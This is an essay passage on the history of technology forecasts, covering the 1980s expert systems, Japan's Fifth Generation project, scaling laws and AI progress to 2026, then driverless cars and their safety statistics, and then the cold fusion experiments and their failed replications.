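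AI recovered in the early 1980s with a more modest product, the expert system. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of if–then rules that programmers had collected by interviewing specialists. One called R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation choose compatible parts for customers' computers and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investment in AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

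These companies promised programs that would match specialists in narrow fields, and some delivered them. But every new situation needed new rules, which often conflicted with old ones, and the programs failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Makers of expensive computers designed for AI also lost customers to cheaper general-purpose machines. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* recalled that by July 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting slow growth and big cutbacks. The collapse is weak evidence about strong AI, because few of these companies had tried to build it. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs.

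Researchers had warned of the disappointment. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, the AI scientist Drew McDermott said that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI winter". That year Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical. This suggested that hardware mattered more than the Dartmouth proposers had thought, but both men concluded that the field needed better programs.

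In 1982 Japan's government started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The machines would reason by logical deduction, with many processors working in parallel. Seven years later the project had a machine with 64 processors instead of the 1,000 its leaders had promised, and the version they brought to America could not talk. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, said its main goal was now parallel processing, not language.

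The project ended in 1992, having missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted, according to a *New York Times* story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software to anyone who would take it. A lack of money does not explain the failure, since public funding was steady for a decade. Creative Computing (1984) reported a planned government contribution of about $450 million, and Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put actual spending at ¥54 billion, or $417 million. Japanese companies had expected to add at least as much.

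The project did produce good engineering. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised its enormous gains from parallel computing and its use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software. Fuchi's team was right that AI would need many processors working at once. But the processors that later made AI work mostly multiplied large tables of numbers, and logical deduction did not help with that.

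### Computing power in retrospect

The fastest computer in 1970, the CDC 7600, cost about $5 million and in practice carried out roughly 10 million arithmetic operations a second. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained a neural network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs. Its top five guesses left out the right answer 15% of the time, against 26% for the next-best entry in that year's main competition. Training AlexNet required about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which took two $500 graphics cards less than a week and would have taken the CDC 7600 about 1,600 years.

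Language models needed far more computation. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or a billion years on the CDC 7600. To finish in a month, the 1970 machine would have needed to be about ten billion times faster. *Timing Technology* says, more cautiously, that the hardware of fifty years ago fell short by a factor of at least a million. Both figures imply that Michie's respondents were wrong about hardware.

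Besides hardware, AI needed a training method and large amounts of data. The usual method of training networks with many layers, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error, became widely known only in 1986. AlexNet needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, and GPT-3 needed hundreds of billions of words, most of them from the web. Michie had identified the central gap in 1973, when he wrote that "inductive generalization", the ability to draw general lessons from examples, was the most interesting capability of all and the least understood. He compared Apollo's guidance computer with a machine sent out to the tobacconist. He argued that programmers could prepare for every likely event on the way to the Moon, but the machine would have to learn because they could not prepare for everything that might happen on the stairs or in the street.

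Neural networks can learn in this way, and they improve at a rate that researchers can predict. A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text, and its loss measures how surprised it is by the word that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss L falls smoothly as the amount of computing C used in training rises:

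L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant they fitted to their results. Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. The formula applies when developers train a model of sensible size on enough text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. The team's model, Chinchilla, was a quarter of the size of an earlier one and was trained on more than four times as much text. It performed better with the same amount of computing.

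AI developers could use the loss as a figure of merit, much as fusion researchers used the triple product, but it had no known threshold. They could use the curve to estimate how well a larger model would predict text, but not at what point it would be able to write a program or prove a theorem. The curve could still justify a large investment, because a company could train several small models, extend the line and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

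### Could anyone have known earlier?

A few people came close. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer. Its components would work together in groups, and no single part would have an easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he noted that simulated networks had a few thousand elements at best, while the brain had billions, and that nobody would know how to connect billions of elements even if they had them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI programs of the time missed much of human thinking. Muehlhauser found his criticisms largely correct and noted that AI researchers hardly answered them.

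From the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated computing power as the main issue. In 1988 he forecast that a $10 million computer would match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer would do so by 2030. Muehlhauser's data include only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. All three extrapolated growth in computing power to predict when computers would reach the brain's estimated level.

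Forecasters who predicted strong AI by comparing computers' speed with the brain's pointed to roughly the right decades, but they could not have known how reliable their method was. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. If computers double in speed every two years, a 10,000-fold difference moves the predicted date by about 27 years. A computer as fast as the brain would also need software capable of strong AI.

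Better evidence appeared in 2001, when Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained four programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "to" and "two", on up to a billion words of text. All four were still improving at the largest size, and the amount of text made more difference than the choice of program. A careful reader could then have suspected that scale would matter a great deal, but not that it would be enough for general abilities. Nobody could have run the test in 1970. It would have been reasonable then to doubt the claim that hardware was sufficient, but not to name a date.

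### Six companies

Cycorp's premise was that people could write down common sense. Douglas Lenat began the work in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project, and turned it into a company in the 1990s. His staff typed in statements such as "people cannot be in two places at once" so that the program, Cyc, could reason from them. Lenat first estimated that the job might take about 250,000 rules, but by 2017 Cyc had more than 24 million rules and facts. He had expected Cyc to eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never read well enough to replace manual entry. Cycorp survived by selling specialised systems to businesses and government agencies.

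Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot pocket organiser, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to copy the way the brain's outer layer learns. The company published theories and sold software that spotted unusual patterns in data, but did not produce a general intelligence. Dileep George, another co-founder, left to start Vicarious in 2010 with a similar interest in the brain. Vicarious believed that a network with the right built-in structure could learn from very few examples. In 2017 it published a system that solved the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots. On a related reading test, the system needed one three-hundredth as much training data as a conventional network.

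DeepMind also started in 2010, in London, and Peter Thiel's venture firm and Elon Musk invested in both companies. DeepMind's founders combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million and then paid for its computing and years of losses. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Two DeepMind scientists won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

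Vicarious meanwhile turned to industrial robots. In April 2022 Google's parent company bought it for about $100 million, less than investors had put in. An investor who judged brain-inspired AI by that price could have concluded that strong AI was still a poor bet. Seven months after the sale, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a rival method and soon attracted a hundred million users.

OpenAI had changed course. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, and its early projects included video games and a robot hand. As language models improved with size, it needed more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Several of the people who had measured the scaling laws left to found Anthropic in 2021. Their premise was unusually easy to check for a startup, because it rested partly on a curve that already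 fitted years of results.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive computing contracts. Customers want the product, but the company has yet to show that it can pay for the computing needed to keep it competitive.

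The companies that fell behind had tried to get by with less computing or data by relying on handwritten knowledge or a better theory of the brain, which was sensible while both resources were scarce. Vicarious's efficiency would have been a large advantage if training data had stayed scarce, but its competitors could use more of it. Waiting would not have helped Cycorp, because its progress was limited by the labour of writing rules.

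### AI in December 2026

AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

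AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Programs and proofs suit AI partly because a computer can check the results. A model can make thousands of attempts in training and learn from the ones that pass, and it can still check its own work after training.

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

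This is a sixteenfold rise in little over a year, a pace that cannot continue for long because the score cannot exceed 100%. The best model still falls short on nearly three-fifths of the projects, but the index compares it with a different specialist each time. Few architects could also animate a cartoon to a professional standard, so almost any single person would score far below 41%.

### Has strong AI arrived?

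Most people now call the goal of strong AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Disputes about whether it has arrived are often about the standard for it, rather than what current systems can do. People differ over whether to compare an AI with one ordinary person or with an expert in every occupation, and over whether it must learn and work without help.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued as early as 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that AI had reached general intelligence. They stressed that a single language model could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and attempt tasks its makers had never planned, which no earlier program could do. They accepted that such models made many mistakes, as the first general-purpose computers did. Judged by generality, their case is much stronger in 2026 than in 2023.

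*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether an AI can match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed, and scores OpenAI's models on each. GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A person who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle to do an office job. Newer models can keep notes and look things up, which partly makes up for this weakness, but people disagree over whether that should count as remembering.

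OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A score of 41.3% on remote freelance projects does not meet this standard. The definition also seems to include physical work, which would make AGI depend on robots that can do manual tasks such as handling a wet glass.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic of the current approach, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that would train AI in other ways. Models built mainly around language have since achieved more in mathematics than his argument suggests. But mathematical proofs do not test the physical understanding he says the models lack, and household robots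 remain unreliable.

If strong AI means doing the full range of human intellectual work as well as the professionals who do it, the Remote Labor Index shows that it had not arrived by December 2026, though the gap was much smaller than a year earlier. If it means matching an ordinary person across most intellectual tasks, it has arguably arrived, with memory and reliability as the main exceptions. Neither answer supports the view that strong AI is still as remote as Lighthill found it.

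In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects the world. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its doctors and persuade its insurers. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and much of the work inside organisations is open-ended.

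More than a billion people use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, so it has spread far faster than the technologies Gross and colleagues studied. But companies may need years to reorganise around AI, even though a person can try a chatbot in a minute. The strongest challenge to Kapoor and colleagues' view is that capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself, by rewriting old software, training staff and drafting new procedures. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but that would speed up the technology more directly than it would change a hospital's liability rules.

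## Driverless cars, which arrived late

Passengers in more than a dozen American cities can now pay for a ride in a car with nobody in the driver's seat. General Motors had told the public to expect automated motoring by 1960, but the first driverless service open to the public began in 2020. The delay was so long that many people concluded the idea had failed.

### From buried cables to desert races

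At the 1939 New York World's Fair, GM's Futurama exhibit carried visitors over a huge model of America as imagined for 1960, with radio control keeping cars a safe distance apart. In 1958 GM engineers steered a Chevrolet along a one-mile test road in Michigan using a cable buried under the surface. Coils on the front of the car picked up the cable's magnetic field, and a motor turned the wheels to follow it. The test worked, but drivers would have had no reason to buy the car until highways were dug up to lay cables. The cable also provided no way to detect a child or a stalled lorry ahead.

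Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer in Munich, fitted a van with cameras and computers, and in 1987 it drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 his team took a Mercedes saloon more than 1,600 kilometres between Munich and Denmark. The car drove itself for about 95% of the distance, once for 158 kilometres at a stretch, but on average a person had to intervene every 9 kilometres.

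In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest with nobody aboard. None finished. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, went just over 7 miles before it got stuck on an embankment. In October 2005 five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of the year before. DARPA held a third race in 2007, on the streets of a closed air base among other moving cars, and six of 11 teams finished.

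Google hired several of the leading racers in 2009 for a project it later named Waymo. By late 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult routes of about 100 miles each on California roads without a driver taking over. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public ten years later.

### Promises with dates, 2012 to 2020

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents began riding in 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel |
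| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver-assistance systems |
| Ford, 2016 | A taxi without a steering wheel or pedals in service by 2021 | Ford never launched it |
| BMW, 2016 | A fully self-driving production car by 2021 | The 2021 model needed a driver |
| Uber, 2016 (internal plan) | 75,000 driverless cars by 2019 | Uber sold the unit in 2020 without launching a driverless service |
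| Tesla, 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| GM's Cruise, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | A paid service by the end of the year | It opened that December, usually with a safety driver |
| Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | The first few carried passengers in 2025, with an employee aboard |

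Google and Waymo kept their promises only because neither had said the driver's seat would be empty. Cruise was three years late. Most of the carmakers set their dates before they had carried any passengers without a driver, and they never delivered what they had described.

### Why a service took so much longer

A team demonstrating a driverless car can choose the route and the weather, and the car only has to succeed once. Suppose a car meets a situation that baffles it every 10,000 miles. A 100-mile demonstration has about a 1% chance of including one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its cars there would have met about 36 such situations a day.

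Some of these situations seem rare only to programmers. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that it repeatedly reclassified her as she approached the car's path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

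To reduce surprises, Waymo maps each area in fine detail before it offers rides there, so the car knows where to expect kerbs, lanes and traffic lights and its software can concentrate on whatever moves. Mapping slows expansion to new cities, however, and a map is least useful where workers have just moved the lanes. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic, according to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, but its corrections evidently had not worked.

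A service also needs people on call for the cases the software cannot resolve. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard's figures. One worker can support many cars because the staff mostly advise the software, whereas 1X's operators move the household robot's hands themselves. But a company has to hire and train remote staff before it can remove its drivers.

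Regulation caused some of the delay. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reported that federal safety guidelines were voluntary in 2017 and that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to create a national framework. The Senate never passed the bill, so companies faced different rules in each state. Arizona explicitly allowed cars without drivers from early 2018, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the public there until October 2020. The law was probably a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of knowing whether the cars were safe.

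### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Human drivers kill more than 30,000 Americans a year, but they drive so much that the rate in 2013 was only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

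Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, here 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of driving n miles with no deaths is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode between 2009 and 2015, about half of one per cent of the total needed. One death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer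 than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles.

The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out, in an exchange reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), that the calculation also assumes the car and its use stay the same. Engineers change the software constantly, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count. No company could have met this test before launching, so companies had to rely on simulation, closed tracks and small pilot services. Injuries are a more practical measure because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show, with the same confidence, that it matches the human rate.

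### Argo, Cruise and Waymo

Ford agreed to invest $1 billion in the startup Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen became a joint owner in 2020. Argo reached a major milestone in May 2022, when it began driving employees around parts of Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel. Five months later both owners stopped funding it and Argo closed. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, and Ford moved its money to driver assistance. Given Argo's recent progress, it more likely closed because Ford was unwilling to keep waiting than because the technology had failed.

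In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that the backlash from an inevitable crash could stop the whole industry. The backlash from this crash helped to stop only Cruise, partly because of how the company treated its regulators.

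Waymo had started earlier than either of them, and its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, could use its advertising revenue to cover years of losses. Waymo also raised money from outsiders. In February 2026 investors put in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October Waymo borrowed another $5 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Long-term funding was necessary, but it does not fully explain why Waymo survived, since GM also funded Cruise generously until the crash. Waymo's safety record gave its backers a reason to continue.

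Driverless cars are not yet profitable. Hong reported that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1% in the previous one. Driverless taxis could still prove economically infeasible at today's costs.

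### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It reached 15 by the end of October. In February, it had said it would use its new funding to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. It had added only about nine by late October, well behind that plan.

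Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* suggested that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. They reached a little over 400,000 that February and just over half a million by November. These rides are still a tiny share of travel. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 equal about 50 minutes of the country's driving.

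Those 271.3 million miles do provide good evidence on injuries. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same areas would have had 841 more injury crashes, making its own rate 82% lower. It estimates a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The smallest, 48%, was in crashes where one vehicle ran into the back of another.

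Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crashes that companies must report to the federal government, followed methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data. The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, so the comparison doesn't address California's complaint. They also include drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts see the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads as another limitation. These flaws could shrink the advantage, but only a very large bias could erase a 95% reduction.

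The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo has almost certainly passed 275 million miles, but the zero-deaths calculation no longer applies because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A fair count would have to consider who caused each crash, but human death rates include deaths regardless of fault.

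Tesla is trying a cheaper method. Its cars use cameras and a neural network trained on video from customers' vehicles, without the laser sensors and detailed maps that Waymo uses. If this proves safe enough, Tesla could expand much faster. By November its taxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, and its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, was running in Austin and Dallas, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, human drivers still supervised its cars. Tesla had also begun selling the Cybercab to select customers for $29,990, according to Sinkewicz's *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (2026).

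TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla's fleet had driven about one million miles without supervision when the Cybercab entered service. Even if nobody had been hurt, that is too few miles to establish that the fleet's injury rate is as low as that of human drivers, and it provides almost no evidence about the death rate.

### What an observer could have known in 2018 and 2022

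In 2018, Herzberg's death and many doubtful promises gave careful observers reason to be skeptical of driverless cars. The best evidence on the other side was that Waymo had been running some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat since late 2017. This was more convincing than a video, which a company can edit, because Waymo could not have faked months of driving on public roads with an empty seat, and it had to pay for anything that went wrong.

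California also made companies report how often a test driver took over. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015, and by 2018 Waymo's averaged about 11,000. Uber's figure for 2018 was less than half a mile. Companies chose their own roads and had some freedom in what to count, so small differences meant little, but differences in counting can't explain a gap of more than 20,000 to one. The observer could have concluded that the leader was improving quickly and that an industry average would be misleading.

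When Argo closed in October 2022, members of the public had been taking Waymo's driverless rides in Phoenix for two years. Cruise was charging for them in San Francisco, and Baidu had just begun to do so in Wuhan and Chongqing. Three companies with separate engineering teams had reached the same stage, which made it unlikely that one firm was hiding a fatal flaw. Even so, the usual complaint was that companies had spent some $100 billion and achieved almost nothing.

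Safety data followed within months. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 such collisions over the same distance. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the result did not show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, but it made it unlikely that they were much more dangerous.

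This evidence supported the view that the driverless car was premature, but it didn't establish when the car would arrive or guarantee that anyone would keep funding it. If Alphabet had given up in 2022, as Ford did, the technical case would have been just as strong, but American passengers might have waited years longer.

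## Cold fusion and hydrino power

Companies and governments have paid for decades of work on cold fusion and hydrinos, but nobody has yet made a usable power source from either. Although Waymo's owner was right to keep funding driverless cars through years of doubt, these cases show that money and persistence are poor evidence that a technology is feasible.

### What Fleischmann and Pons reported

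On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had run an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. The current split the water, and deuterium collected inside an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. The cells usually stayed at about 30 °C, but in some experiments the temperature jumped to about 50 °C for two days or more with no change in input power. Fleischmann and Pons calculated that this was more heat than any chemical reaction could supply.

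Physicists doubted cold fusion because palladium does not bring deuterium nuclei close enough together. Nuclei repel each other and must come within about 10⁻⁵ nanometres to fuse. They can occasionally cross a wider gap by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls steeply with distance. In deuterium gas, the two nuclei of a molecule are 0.074 nanometres apart, and a mass of gas as heavy as the Sun would produce about one fusion a year, according to *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the Energy Research Advisory Board's report to the US Department of Energy. In palladium the nuclei are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, so fusion should be even rarer. Explaining the reported heat would require raising the rate by a factor of at least 10⁴⁰.

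Fusion at low temperatures is possible in one special case. A muon, a particle 207 times as heavy as an electron, can bind two deuterium nuclei so tightly that they fuse. Physicists can do this reliably, but making the muons takes more energy than the fusions release. Fleischmann and Pons had no muon source, so their result would have required an unknown nuclear process.

### The missing neutrons

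When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always do one of two things, about equally often. They make light helium (helium-3) and a neutron, releasing 3.27 million electronvolts, or they make tritium and a proton, releasing 4.03 million. The average is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires:

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second

Half of those fusions would release a neutron. A cell giving off one watt of fusion heat would emit more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to give someone working beside it a lethal dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported only about a billionth of the neutrons that the heat they claimed would have produced.

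Supporters of cold fusion answered that fusion might work differently inside a metal. About once in ten million fusions, two deuterium nuclei form ordinary helium and a powerful gamma ray. If palladium made this outcome the usual one, there would be few neutrons. But nobody detected the gamma rays either, so the metal would also have to absorb their energy as heat. Palladium would have to speed up fusion enormously as well, and no accepted theory explained any of these three effects.

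### Why replications failed

Scientists began trying to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement. In the papers and manuscripts that the Energy Research Advisory Board panel tabulated, five groups reported excess heat and 13 found none. That December, Physics Today reported that attempts had failed at MIT, Caltech and hundreds of other places. Some early positive results also turned out to be errors. The Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim three days later because its detectors gave false readings when they got warm. A researcher at Texas A&M University who had found tritium eventually traced it to contaminated palladium.

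Excess heat is easy to miscalculate in these cells. Splitting heavy water stores energy in the gases it produces, about 1.53 watts for each amp of current. If the gases bubble away, the experimenter assumes that this energy leaves with them. If a cell runs at 5 volts and 1 amp, it draws 5 watts, of which the gases should carry off 1.53 and leave 3.47 as heat. But if a quarter of the gas recombines inside the cell, the heat rises to 3.85 watts. The experimenter then sees an "excess" of 0.38 watts, nearly 8% of the input, without any fusion.

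Sealed cells avoid this error by recombining all the gas on purpose, and most experimenters who used them found no excess heat. Recombination probably does not explain every report. The panel could not account for occasional bursts in which cells seemed to give off much more power than they drew. But on its laboratory visits, the panel never saw a running cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

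The best reply came from Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California. The group reported that the excess heat depended on how much deuterium the palladium held. None of the 19 electrodes that stayed below 0.9 deuterium atoms per palladium atom produced excess heat, but all 15 that reached 0.95 did. Most of the failed replications had not reported this ratio, so they might have missed the effect. If McKubre was right, results should have become consistent as other groups learned to load palladium properly.

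They had not done so by 2004, when 18 scientists reviewed the evidence for the U.S. Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions*. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and only one found it convincing. Experimenters had reported helium in five of 16 cells that seemed to produce heat, but the levels were barely above background, and air also contains helium. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, wrote that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade.

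Some wealthy backers had already given up on cold fusion. Toyota paid for Fleischmann and Pons to continue their research in France from 1992, but its laboratory stopped the work in 1998. Japan's government spent about $20 million on a separate five-year programme. Its director, once a supporter of cold fusion, said in 1997 that the programme had not achieved what the field first claimed.

### Google's re-examination

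In 2015, about 30 researchers from several North American universities and a national laboratory began a new Google-funded investigation of cold fusion. *Google funds cold fusion research* puts the cost at about $10 million. The team, led by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, tested three of the field's best-known claims. Its members shared their data and reviewed one another's work, and they avoided publicity until they published their results in *Nature* in May 2019.

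The first test followed McKubre's work on heavily loaded palladium. The team tried many kinds of electrode in water-based cells, but only one sample passed the 0.875 loading ratio at which McKubre had begun to see heat. The researchers also found that a standard way of calculating this ratio overestimated it, so some earlier experimenters may have loaded their palladium less fully than they thought.

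For the second claim, the team heated nickel powder with a hydrogen-rich compound, a combination that others had reported produced more than 10% excess heat. The team built calorimeters, instruments that measure heat, to work at up to 1,200 °C, and usually tested each set of conditions in four identical ones. None of the 420 samples tested over 16 months produced excess heat, and the measurements were precise enough to rule out an excess of more than about 8%.

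The third experiment tested an earlier group's claim that firing pulses of deuterium ions into palladium wire produced tritium. After exposures of up to several weeks, the wires contained no extra tritium. The team detected neutrons, but ordinary fusion explains them, because the ions struck the wire at high speed.

The nickel result is strong evidence against the claim it tested. The palladium result is weaker evidence, because the team could not reliably create the conditions that supporters consider necessary. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reported that the researchers thought scientists might have dismissed the subject too soon. The physicist Frank Close disagreed, arguing that being unable to rule out an idea completely is not a good reason to pursue it.

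Berlinguette's team later found a real but much smaller effect. Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that the researchers fired deuterium at palladium and got 15% more fusion when they also used electricity to load deuterium into the metal. This does not support the 1989 claim, because the fast deuterium caused the fusion, the usual neutrons appeared, and the machine used billions of times more power than the fusion released.

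### The American grants

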